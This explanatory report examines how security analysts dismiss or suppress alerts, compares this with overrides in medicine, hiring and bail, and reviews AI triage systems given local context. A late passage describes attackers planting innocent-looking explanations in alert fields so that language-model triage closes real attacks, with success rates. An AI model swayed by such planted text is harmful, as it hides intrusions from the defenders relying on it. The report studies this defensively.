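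The reasons can also overlap. Galea told The Register that 3CX had double-checked the alert and judged it false. SC Magazine's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps* reports his other explanation, that the company did not act at once because such warnings were so frequent. Both may be true. Frequent false alarms leave people less time to check each alert and make it easier to assume that a new one is probably false too. More time might not have protected 3CX's customers, though, since they discussed the alert for several days and still had only their trust in the supplier to go on.

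### Why correct dismissals leave no incident report

Incident reports contain a selected sample of dismissed alerts, in which nearly all the dismissals were wrong. When an analyst correctly attributes an alert to the database team's backup and closes it, no harm follows and nobody investigates or writes about it. The same decision may end up in a public report if the supposed backup script belonged to an intruder and someone later discovers the theft.

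The bias is large. Suppose analysts at many SOCs dismiss 10,000 alerts because of local facts and are right about 9,990. The other ten are intrusions, of which the victims eventually discover four, and two of those become public. A reader of the public reports would find two dismissals, both wrong, although 99.9% of the decisions were correct. The SOCs' own alert records have the opposite bias, because analysts recorded the undiscovered intrusions as harmless.

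Public accounts of successful investigations are similarly selective. The Cyber Safety Review Board described Big Yellow Taxi because one of its alerts exposed a serious intrusion. The board mentioned the rule's earlier false positives but did not report how many there were or how long staff spent on them. Other organizations may have written equally careful rules that have never caught anyone, and nobody would publish a review of those. The case shows that a local baseline can expose an intrusion that the vendor missed, but not how often such baselines justify the work.

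The same bias makes it unsafe to rank kinds of explanation by how often they appear in incident reports. The following example, again with invented numbers, compares two kinds of dismissal.

| Basis for dismissal | Alerts dismissed | Intrusions dismissed | Intrusions publicly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar explanation | 100,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Corroborated explanation | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |

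In this example, familiar explanations account for 20 public failures and corroborated explanations for two, but both kinds are wrong 0.2% of the time. The counts differ because analysts rely on familiar explanations ten times as often. The same counts could also appear if analysts used both kinds equally often and familiar explanations were ten times as likely to be wrong, so readers who see only the last column can't tell which is the case. There are better reasons than these counts to prefer corroborated explanations.

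Public reports may also overrepresent clumsy intrusions. An intruder who imitates a backup well enough to pass every check is less likely to be discovered, and so less likely to be reported, than one who uses a server nobody recognizes.

Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because an investigator works back from a known intrusion to the alert it triggered, while the analyst saw that alert among many others without knowing which would matter. At the government organization, staff faced thousands of false positives along with the few alerts that the testers caused. Marking the server alert as a false positive was still a mistake, because the staff knew they had failed to identify the server. But some of the testers' other alerts may have looked no different from the actual false positives.

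People also give their reasons after learning they were wrong, often while customers and journalists are asking who was to blame. Galea's account of the VirusTotal check may well be accurate, but it was the company's defense. A note an analyst wrote when closing the alert would be better evidence of what the analyst believed and checked.

Red-team tests avoid part of this problem because the testers know what they did and can find out how the defenders responded, even if the defenders never noticed the intrusion. That is how CISA could report the dismissed server alert.

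The tests aren't a random sample either, because organizations ask CISA to test them. Starks notes that CISA has published few such reports since the first in 2023. The tests also mostly measure what happens to real attacks, so they show that an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert but not how many harmless alerts the same analyst correctly dismissed for the same reason.

A red team could measure both with paired alerts, as in the experiment proposed for the PowerShell script. An approved backup would trigger the alert on one night, and an imitation of it would trigger the alert on another. If the testers repeated this across enough SOCs and recorded the reason for each decision, they could report how often each kind of local explanation was right, including the times when nothing went wrong.

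## Overrides in medicine, hiring and the courts, where outcomes can be checked

A SOC seldom learns whether it was right to dismiss an alert. A hospital can see whether a patient reacted badly to a drug, an employer knows how long a new worker stayed, and a court knows whether a released defendant came back. People in these fields also override warnings or scores because of something they know about the case, and researchers have compared those overrides with the outcomes. None of the studies involved security analysts, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation. The hiring test and the court's risk score were statistical models, like vendor detection models, while drug alerts mostly come from written rules.

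### Doctors who override drug-safety alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug or that it interacts with another one. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. One of the most common reasons is that the patient has tolerated the drug before, which resembles an analyst's reasoning that a flagged script has run before.

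*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. In many, pharmacists or physicians later checked patients' charts and judged each override against written criteria. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert. At one teaching hospital, reviewers approved 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but only 62% of overrides of interaction alerts.

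A few of the studies looked beyond reviewers' approval to an actual outcome, whether patients were harmed. The most detailed figures, from intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, cover injuries that the drug definitely or possibly caused.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Injuries per 100 appropriate overrides | Injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
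| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |

Across all five types, there were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate were therefore more dangerous, which is some reason to think it would be worth having a second analyst review dismissed alerts.

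About five in six inappropriate overrides led to no injury that anyone found. A doctor who regularly made such overrides would see most patients come through unharmed, even in intensive care, where staff watch patients closely.

The table also shows that a high override rate can result from poor alerts. Doctors overrode nearly all the kidney alerts, and reviewers usually agreed with those decisions. Doctors overrode very few of the alerts about older patients, and were usually wrong when they did. In an earlier intensive care study in the same review, reviewers approved only 27% of kidney alert overrides, so the approval rate probably depends on both which alerts the software raises and the doctors' judgment.

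Careless people can look skilled when most alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. A doctor who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts was probably lower than usual.

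### Whether the patient really had tolerated the drug

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues compared prescribers' stated reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts with patients' charts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496, or 68%, to be appropriate.

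In 78 cases, the prescriber's reason was that the patient had already tolerated the combination. The researchers accepted this if the patient had been taking the newer drug long enough for it to reach a steady level in the body, which was true in 63 of those cases.

The prescribers did much worse when their reason was a promise. They chose "Will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but ordered the test in time for only 43. Unlike a claim about the past, which is already true or false when the prescriber makes it, a promise depends on a busy person remembering it later. An analyst who closes an alert with the note "Will keep an eye on this server" makes the same kind of promise, and the SOC should treat the alert as open until someone has checked the server again.

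Experience didn't make clinicians' stated reasons more reliable. Those reasons held up in 67 of staff physicians' 143 appropriate overrides (47%), compared with 147 of 195 (75%) for everyone else, including nurses and trainees.

A fact can also be available and true without having influenced the decision. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers received at an Alabama hospital in 2023. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of those alerts, and 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug. Some prescribers may have known things that the records lacked. But physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason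 for the override, such as the default. If so, the hospital's records contained sound reasons for many overrides that the prescribers didn't use.

A patient who has received a drug before may not have tolerated it. In about a quarter of the cases with an earlier dose, the patient had received the drug only before the hospital recorded the allergy, so an earlier dose could have caused the reaction. Poly and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had supposedly taken it before without trouble. The patient developed a rash. Similarly, an analyst who is reassured that a script ran last month should ask whether that run was legitimate.

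Prescribers sometimes use the patient's history when deciding whether to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about common painkillers, for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and 4% of the alerts for other patients. The difference shows that the history mattered to them, but it doesn't show that they were right to rely on it, because a patient who tolerated a low dose may not tolerate a higher one.

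A SOC could make the same comparison with its own records. If analysts say they dismiss alerts because a job is on the approved list, they should dismiss far fewer alerts about jobs that aren't on it.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the firms introduced the test.

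The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant from the same pool went unhired. They measured the result by how long the new workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms, which paid for weeks of training and lost half their workers within about 99 days.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations had worse hires, whereas they should have had better ones if they made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked. People hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average left 6% to 7% sooner, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same location from similar applicants. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

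These averages don't show that any particular exception was a mistake. However, managers sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month, which let the researchers compare that applicant with the one hired first. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellows, a difference too small to be sure of.

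Managers might have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this at the six firms that had records of hourly output. A more serious weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the green applicants turned the job down. The results held up in pools with plenty of green applicants, where this is less likely.

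The study can't distinguish managers who misjudged applicants from those who favored people they liked. It also concerns simple jobs, and Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private impressions to be more useful in complex ones. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so, like analysts, they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

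*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided whether to release defendants or detain them before trial. A score based mainly on age, criminal record and current charges came with a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

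By law, the judges were to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers could score their decisions on those two outcomes. But neither can happen while a defendant is in jail, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. A dismissed alert that nobody investigates leaves the same gap in the evidence.

The researchers filled the gap by using the court's case assignments. Within a given shift, the court assigned defendants to judges more or less by chance, so all the judges faced a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their defendants showed roughly how the whole mix would behave if released. From this, the researchers estimated what would have happened if decisions had followed the score, with the same share of defendants released as under each judge. The shares had to match because a judge who releases fewer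 people may have fewer failures without being any better at choosing whom to release.

On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, on a base of about 16%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

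Doctors may do no better when they override treatment guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of a heart-rhythm disorder by Abaluck and colleagues (2021), which found that most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random.

Overrides toward caution are harder to interpret. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that reoffending consistently fell when parole officers chose stricter supervision than a risk score called for. But stricter supervision may reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so this result doesn't show that the officers chose the right people. Similarly, a SOC that escalates more alerts will usually catch more intrusions, even if its analysts choose the extra alerts badly.

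### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably identify which individual judges beat the score. To compare judges, they put each one in the "high-skill" group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the score. The group therefore probably includes some judges who didn't beat it, and the differences between the groups are only suggestive. Those differences do seem to reflect more than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half.

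The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience made no clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The judges' performance seems to have depended on how they used information that the score left out. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions using only the information available to both the judges and the score. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that modeled them, so they were apparently getting something useful from the remaining information. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that this kind of information made their decisions less accurate.

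Most of this information was written down. The judges generally decided before the hearing, from a report that included the charges, the defendant's address and any special concerns noted by court staff. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the concerns staff had noted. In a survey, the weaker judges considered demographic factors such as race much more important than the better judges did, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

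Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable improvement in results.

All the judges therefore had accurate facts that the score lacked, but an out-of-state address did not justify overriding it, because it hardly distinguished the people who would come back from those who wouldn't.

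### Where the comparison with intruders fails

A patient's allergy doesn't change in response to doctors' reasons for overriding an alert, but people can adapt to how they are judged. Job applicants may rehearse for interviews, and defendants may make promises they won't keep. An intruder can go further by studying what a SOC treats as normal and copying it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of patients who would be fine on a drug have taken it before without trouble, compared with 7% of those who would react badly. Past use without trouble is then ten times as common among the safe patients, and it probably will be next year too. Suppose also that "This job has run before" is at first equally informative in a SOC, true of 70% of harmless alerts and 7% of intrusions. If intruders start hiding in existing jobs, it might become true of 50% of intrusions, which would make it only 1.4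 times as common among harmless alerts. The harmless alerts would look the same as before, so the analysts would have no reason to notice the change.

A hospital can learn from several years of records that a particular reason for overriding a model is usually sound. A security operations center (SOC) can learn this only about the intruders it has already faced, and it has to keep testing the reason against new attempts to imitate legitimate activity.

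Intrusions are also much rarer than missed court dates. The judges averaged about 611 cases each. At typical release and failure rates, about 80 of a judge's released defendants would have missed court or been arrested, which was still too few to measure most judges individually. In the earlier PowerShell example, an analyst who dismissed 611 alerts because "We run scripts like this" would miss about two intrusions. No manager could rank analysts on so few misses, even if every missed intrusion were eventually discovered.

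The courts usually find out about their more alarming mistake, releasing a defendant who is then arrested again, because that defendant comes back before a judge. When a SOC makes its more alarming mistake and dismisses an alert about a real attack, the error usually stays hidden.

Judges and analysts also differ in what happens when they don't override. A judge who doesn't override the score follows its recommendation, which decides the case, whereas an analyst who doesn't dismiss an alert investigates it and may still find it harmless. The poor results of most judges therefore don't justify treating every "malicious" verdict as final, though they are a better argument against closing alerts based on facts nobody has tested.

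### What a SOC could borrow

A SOC could use the bail study's method, though not its numbers. Many SOCs give the next alert in a shared queue to whichever analyst is free, which is close to assigning alerts at random. Suppose two analysts each receive 10,000 similar alerts. The first investigates all of them and finds 50 intrusions, while the second investigates 2,000 and finds 20. The second analyst has probably dismissed about 30 intrusions, and the SOC can estimate this without reopening any of the dismissed alerts.

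Chance could easily shift either count by seven or so, and if intrusions were rarer, the SOC would have to combine many analysts' results. It would also have to stop analysts from choosing easy alerts, because the comparison works only if both receive the same mix. The method also has a limit that the courts don't face, because an imitation good enough to fool even the analyst who investigates everything will be missing from both counts.

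## Permanent exceptions and AI triage systems given written local knowledge

A doctor who overrides a drug alert decides about one prescription, but an analyst can have software repeat a decision for years, either by writing an exception or by giving an AI triage system a note about the local network. This saves a lot of work if the analyst was right and nothing changes. If the analyst was wrong or something does change, the software repeats the mistake on every similar alert, and probably nobody notices.

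The evidence on permanent exceptions comes mostly from vendors' instructions and one simulation. The AI triage systems judged alerts from both rules and learned detectors, so their results aren't only about vendor models.

### From one closed alert to a standing instruction

An analyst who decides that the 2 a.m. script is the nightly backup can close the alert as expected activity, which settles only that event. The analyst can also suppress similar alerts so that they no longer appear in the queue, or can exclude the script or its folder so that some or all of the detection software stops examining it. Another option is to write a note that an AI triage system will read when it judges later alerts.

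Microsoft lets customers suppress a specific alert on one device, or all alerts with the same title across the organization. Suppressing by title can be dangerous for an alert about encoded PowerShell. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 of 200,000 such alerts came from intrusions. An analyst who correctly attributed one alert to a backup and then suppressed the title across the organization would hide all 1,000.

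For a false positive, Microsoft recommends classifying the alert, suppressing it if the customer knows the file or process, reversing any automatic action and submitting the file for analysis. It recommends adding an exclusion last, and only if necessary, because an exclusion creates "a protection gap". Submitting the file can help with a false alarm but helps little with a benign trigger such as the backup.

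Suppression can also remove part of a larger pattern. Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, link alerts that share an address, machine or username, because many alerts are ambiguous alone. Their example is password guessing, which is much more interesting if the same user then logs in from a suspicious location. A SOC that had suppressed the guessing as noise might see only the login. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded analysts cope, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

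### What an exception for the backup script would cover

Suppose the database team saves its script as backup.ps1 and signs it with the company's certificate. Each of the following exceptions would stop tonight's alert, but they would cover very different future events.

| Exception based on | What it covers | How an intruder could fall within it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Any file called backup.ps1 | By giving another script that name |
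| Folder | Everything saved in the folder | By saving a file there |
| Signer | Everything signed with the certificate | By misusing a signed tool, or tampering with one before it is signed |
| Hash | Exact copies of this version | By running the real script for another purpose |
| Host | The flagged behavior by anyone on this server | By reaching the server |
| Account | The flagged behavior by this account on any machine | By stealing the account |

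The signer exception would not have protected 3CX's customers, because 3CX itself had signed the tampered application. The safety of the folder exception depends on who can write to the folder, which an analyst can check. Sophos, a security company, warns customers who need to exclude one program, such as app.exe, against excluding *.exe, which would also exclude any malware with that extension.

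Excluding PowerShell itself would be worse than any exception in the table. On every operating system, Microsoft's process exclusions also stop its Network Protection feature from inspecting the excluded process's traffic. The exclusion would therefore remove a check on where the copied data is going, which is one of the best ways to tell the backup from a theft. Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions* advises against excluding certain files, folders and processes, even if customers trust them.

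Folder exclusions also differ in what they cover. According to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*, these exclusions apply to antivirus scans and real-time protection but not to everything in Defender for Endpoint, so an analyst may exclude a folder and still get the alert. On Linux, Microsoft offers a "global" exclusion that stops the EDR alerts too. An analyst annoyed by a repeated alert could easily switch to the global exclusion without considering how much more it hides.

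An exception based on the script's hash looks safest, but it stops matching whenever the database team edits the script. The alerts then return, and someone may exempt the whole folder instead to stop them. It is better to update the hash as part of approving the edit.

Combining conditions makes an exception narrower. The backup exception could require the approved hash as well as the usual server, account, storage machine and start time. An intruder would have to meet all five conditions, and even then the copy would end up on the company's own storage machine. Six separate exceptions, one for each row of the table, would be broader because an intruder would need to match only one.

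*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gives some idea of how exceptions affect false positives and missed attacks. It simulates a large technology company's network, where a set of correlation rules raised 4,310 false positives a day and caught 69% of attacks. The researchers then suppressed each rule for the particular users, machines and services that had set it off during normal activity. With these exceptions, the rules raised 62 false positives a day and caught 60% of attacks. Most SOCs would accept the lower detection rate, since nobody can investigate 4,310 false positives a day. But the exceptions made the rules miss more attacks even in a simulation where the researchers knew which activity was normal.

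### Owners, expiry dates and change records

Sophos' *Using exclusions safely* recommends limiting exceptions to particular users or devices and checking whether the customer still needs them. Microsoft's *Exclusions overview* tells customers to review exclusions periodically and remove those they no longer need. This is good advice, but a SOC with hundreds of exceptions will struggle to follow it if nobody remembers what each one was for.

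Each exception should therefore have a named owner who knows the activity. The backup exception should belong to someone on the database team, since the analyst who wrote it won't hear when the team changes products. If the owner leaves, the exception should be reassigned or end. Even a SOC can quickly lose track of its own equipment, as the Illinois center did with its undocumented test scanner.

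A link to the change record lets a reviewer compare what the company approved with what the exception covers. If the record approves one script on one server and the exception covers a whole folder on every server, the reviewer can see the problem without knowing anything about backups. The link also means that when the database team files a change to retire the script, the same change can remove the exception.

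An expiry date protects against people forgetting to remove exceptions they no longer need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a SOC adds ten exceptions a week and needs each for a year on average. After three years without expiry dates, it will have 1,560 exceptions and need only about 520. If exceptions instead expire after 90 days unless the owner renews them, an unneeded one lasts about 45 more days on average, so the SOC will have about 64 unneeded exceptions at any time instead of 1,040.

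Renewing exceptions takes about 45 decisions a week. Owners who get too many requests may approve them all without looking, which would bring back the 1,040. It helps to ask a question that takes some knowledge to answer, such as which machine the backup now copies to. The SOC could also make exceptions expire sooner on important servers than on test machines.

### How many dismissed alerts to re-examine

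The SOC can't use these safeguards to measure how often its dismissals are wrong. To measure that, someone has to reopen a random sample of dismissed alerts and investigate each one without seeing the original analyst's reason.

If a share *r* of dismissals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *r*.

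| Share of dismissals that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.33% | About 900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 0.33% row is the worked example in which analysts dismissed alerts with the reason "We run scripts like this". Reopening a sample of 900 alerts at 50 each would cost 45,000, whereas the 600 intrusions those analysts missed would cost 60 million. The sample is well worth the money if the SOC acts on the findings.

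If a SOC reopens 300 of the roughly 180,000 dismissals in that example and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, but that still allows for up to 1,800 missed intrusions. Finding three mistakes in a sample of 900 would also leave the rate uncertain, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 1%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every mistake. If they catch only 80%, the SOC needs 373 alerts instead of 299 to detect a 1% error rate.

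Recording the reason for each dismissal can greatly reduce the number of alerts a SOC has to reopen to find a mistake. Suppose 2% of dismissals rest on one reason that is wrong a tenth of the time, and the other 98% are all correct. Then 0.2% of dismissals are wrong, and the SOC would need to sample about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If it samples only the dismissals that gave the unreliable reason, it needs 29. The SOC won't know in advance which reason is unreliable, but it could reopen 29 alerts for each of 20 common reasons, and the total of 580 would still be less than half of 1,500.

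Sampling is a poor way to find errors when dismissals are nearly always right. When analysts in the worked example made all three checks, only ten of about 179,000 dismissals were wrong. The SOC would have to reopen about 46,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. It would learn more from a red team that imitates the backup and tries to pass the checks.

Sampling dismissed alerts is meant to find bad habits and bad exceptions, which the SOC can then correct for every future alert. It is unlikely to catch a particular intruder. If an intruder caused one of 180,000 dismissed alerts, a random sample of 300 would have about a one in 600 chance of including it.

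The sample should include suppressed alerts if the product records them. Files the software never examined leave no alert to reopen, so the SOC has to test those exclusions separately, for example by placing a harmless test file in the excluded folder to see which remaining defenses detect it.

### AI triage with and without local context

A note for an AI triage system is more flexible than an exception because the system can weigh it against the other evidence. The note is also less predictable because nobody can list in advance which alerts it will affect. Whether such notes help depends a good deal on what "context" means.

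*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which information analysts looked at in earlier investigations and suggests what to look at next. The information consisted of groups of network measurements, such as packet counts and details of the data sent. The researchers took it from two public datasets and removed the source and destination IP addresses. The assistant therefore had no information about who owned a machine or what a company had approved.

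The assistant learned from simulated analysts, programs that the researchers rewarded for correct, confident decisions. Its suggestions raised the simulated analysts' F1 scores by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. The researchers also tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts using all the data and four similar ones using only the data the assistant selected. Correct answers rose from 34 of 52 to 45 of 52, and the average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142.

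Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one kind of alert, in which a classifier had wrongly flagged harmless traffic. When participants could switch between the selected data and the full data, they again got only 34 right, though they always did this part last and may have been tired. The study suggests that novices do better with less data if someone has chosen it well, but it isn't evidence that knowing an organization helps.

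*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests organizational context more directly. The researchers gave a language model alerts from their simulated company, with or without tables that described its devices, services and software builds and linked them to people. After the model's triage, the company's analysts still received alerts for 30% of the attacks (about 22 of 73) with the tables and 21% (about 15) without them, with the same number of false positives. In this test, local facts helped mainly by preventing the model from dismissing attacks.

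Even with the tables, though, the model missed 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier detection stages had found, because it closed every alert for them. The simulation's tables also stayed complete and correct, and few real companies keep theirs that way.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used real alerts from a large company's SOC. The system writes a document of a few pages on how to judge one type of alert at that company, based on how analysts handled 100 earlier alerts of that type. A language model then follows the document when it triages new alerts. The researchers tested the model with documents written by three methods and with no document, on 150 later alerts of each type. The table shows the percentage of threats that the model escalated, averaged over three runs.

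| Type of alert | Threats | No document | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 66 | 97.7% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious program | 60 | 77.3% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 80.7% |
| Possible password theft | 19 | 82.7% | 49.0% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

GEPA and ACE are general methods for improving a model's instructions, and here they optimized for overall accuracy. For every type of alert, the model missed more threats with GEPA's documents than with no document. REFINE accepts a document only if the model escalates every threat among the 100 earlier alerts. With REFINE's documents, the model caught at least as many threats as with no document, and its overall accuracy improved for three of the four alert types. Written local knowledge can therefore make triage better or much worse, depending on what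 its author is trying to achieve.

In one draft, the system added a rule for dismissing alerts about password theft when a program had several signs of being trusted. Accuracy on the earlier alerts rose from 56% to 86%, but the model now missed two of the eight threats. A later version required escalation for little-known software that had a valid signature but lacked other identifying details. With that change, the model caught both threats again, and accuracy rose to 91%. An analyst who counted only the alerts the first rule correctly closed would have kept it.

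### Models trained on analysts' past decisions

The "threats" in that table are alerts that the company's analysts had escalated, so, as with Microsoft's grading model, the test can't reveal intrusions that the analysts wrongly dismissed.

The same problem affects a larger system at Sophos, which monitors other companies' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. The model counts how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers. Over six months, the system closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

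The customer's own history influenced the predictions more than the history of all customers did. This is some evidence that local patterns add information a vendor can't get by pooling data. But the history consists of analysts' decisions, and in the main evaluation those decisions also determined what counted as an error.

Sophos doesn't train the system on alerts that the system itself closed, so that it doesn't learn from its own output. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't remove the analysts' earlier mistakes, and it leaves fewer recent human decisions about the kinds of alert that the system usually closes. A SOC could address both problems by having analysts fully investigate a random sample of the alerts that the system would have closed.

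Even with correct labels, a triage model can wrongly close alerts, especially those from unfamiliar types of attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a small language model trained on simulated alerts with known causes. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts from familiar types of attack and 36% of those from types missing from its training. A second round of training cut these figures to 2% and 13%.

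### Stale and planted context

Written knowledge goes out of date in two ways. The notes may omit a new program, which usually causes unnecessary escalations. They may also still describe a program as approved after the company has retired it, which can hide an intruder.

With Chen and colleagues' document on password theft, the model was 91% accurate on the earlier alerts but only 54% accurate on the later ones. About 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier set, such as new security tools. The model correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from programs in the earlier set and 47.4% of those from new programs. It still escalated every threat, so the outdated document wasted analysts' time but didn't cause the model to miss any attacks.

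With the document on suspicious programs, the model made the more dangerous kind of error. It had escalated every threat among the earlier alerts but missed about 12 of the 60 later ones. The paper does not establish whether outdated notes were the cause. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of automatically closed alerts and, as soon as one of them turns out to be a threat, rewriting the document from recent decisions rather than adding more rules, because old decisions may no longer apply. REFINE's documents were a third to a twelfth as long as ACE's, so staff could realistically read and correct them.

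An intruder may also supply false context. Some of the text in an alert comes from whoever caused it, including file names, command lines and the reasons users give for requesting access. *Dynamic Reasoning* simulated an attacker who put innocent explanations in these fields and tried again after each failure. Among attacks that the weaker of two models had not already dismissed, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. The stronger model closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts added none. The researchers had told both models to treat every field as untrusted, but a plausible explanation could still lead them to close an alert. The REFINE study did not cover this risk because it assumed that nobody had tampered with analysts' decisions or the records the system looked up.

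A SOC can limit the damage by restricting what the model may decide. In the simulation's final design, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model hid none of the other 25. However, it hid four attacks when the researchers ran the same design on new simulated data.

The notes can also point to evidence instead of supplying a conclusion. A note such as "The 2 a.m. script on this server is harmless" gives the model a reason to close the alert no matter who ran the script. A safer note would list the change record, the approved hash and the storage machine, and require escalation if any of them doesn't match.
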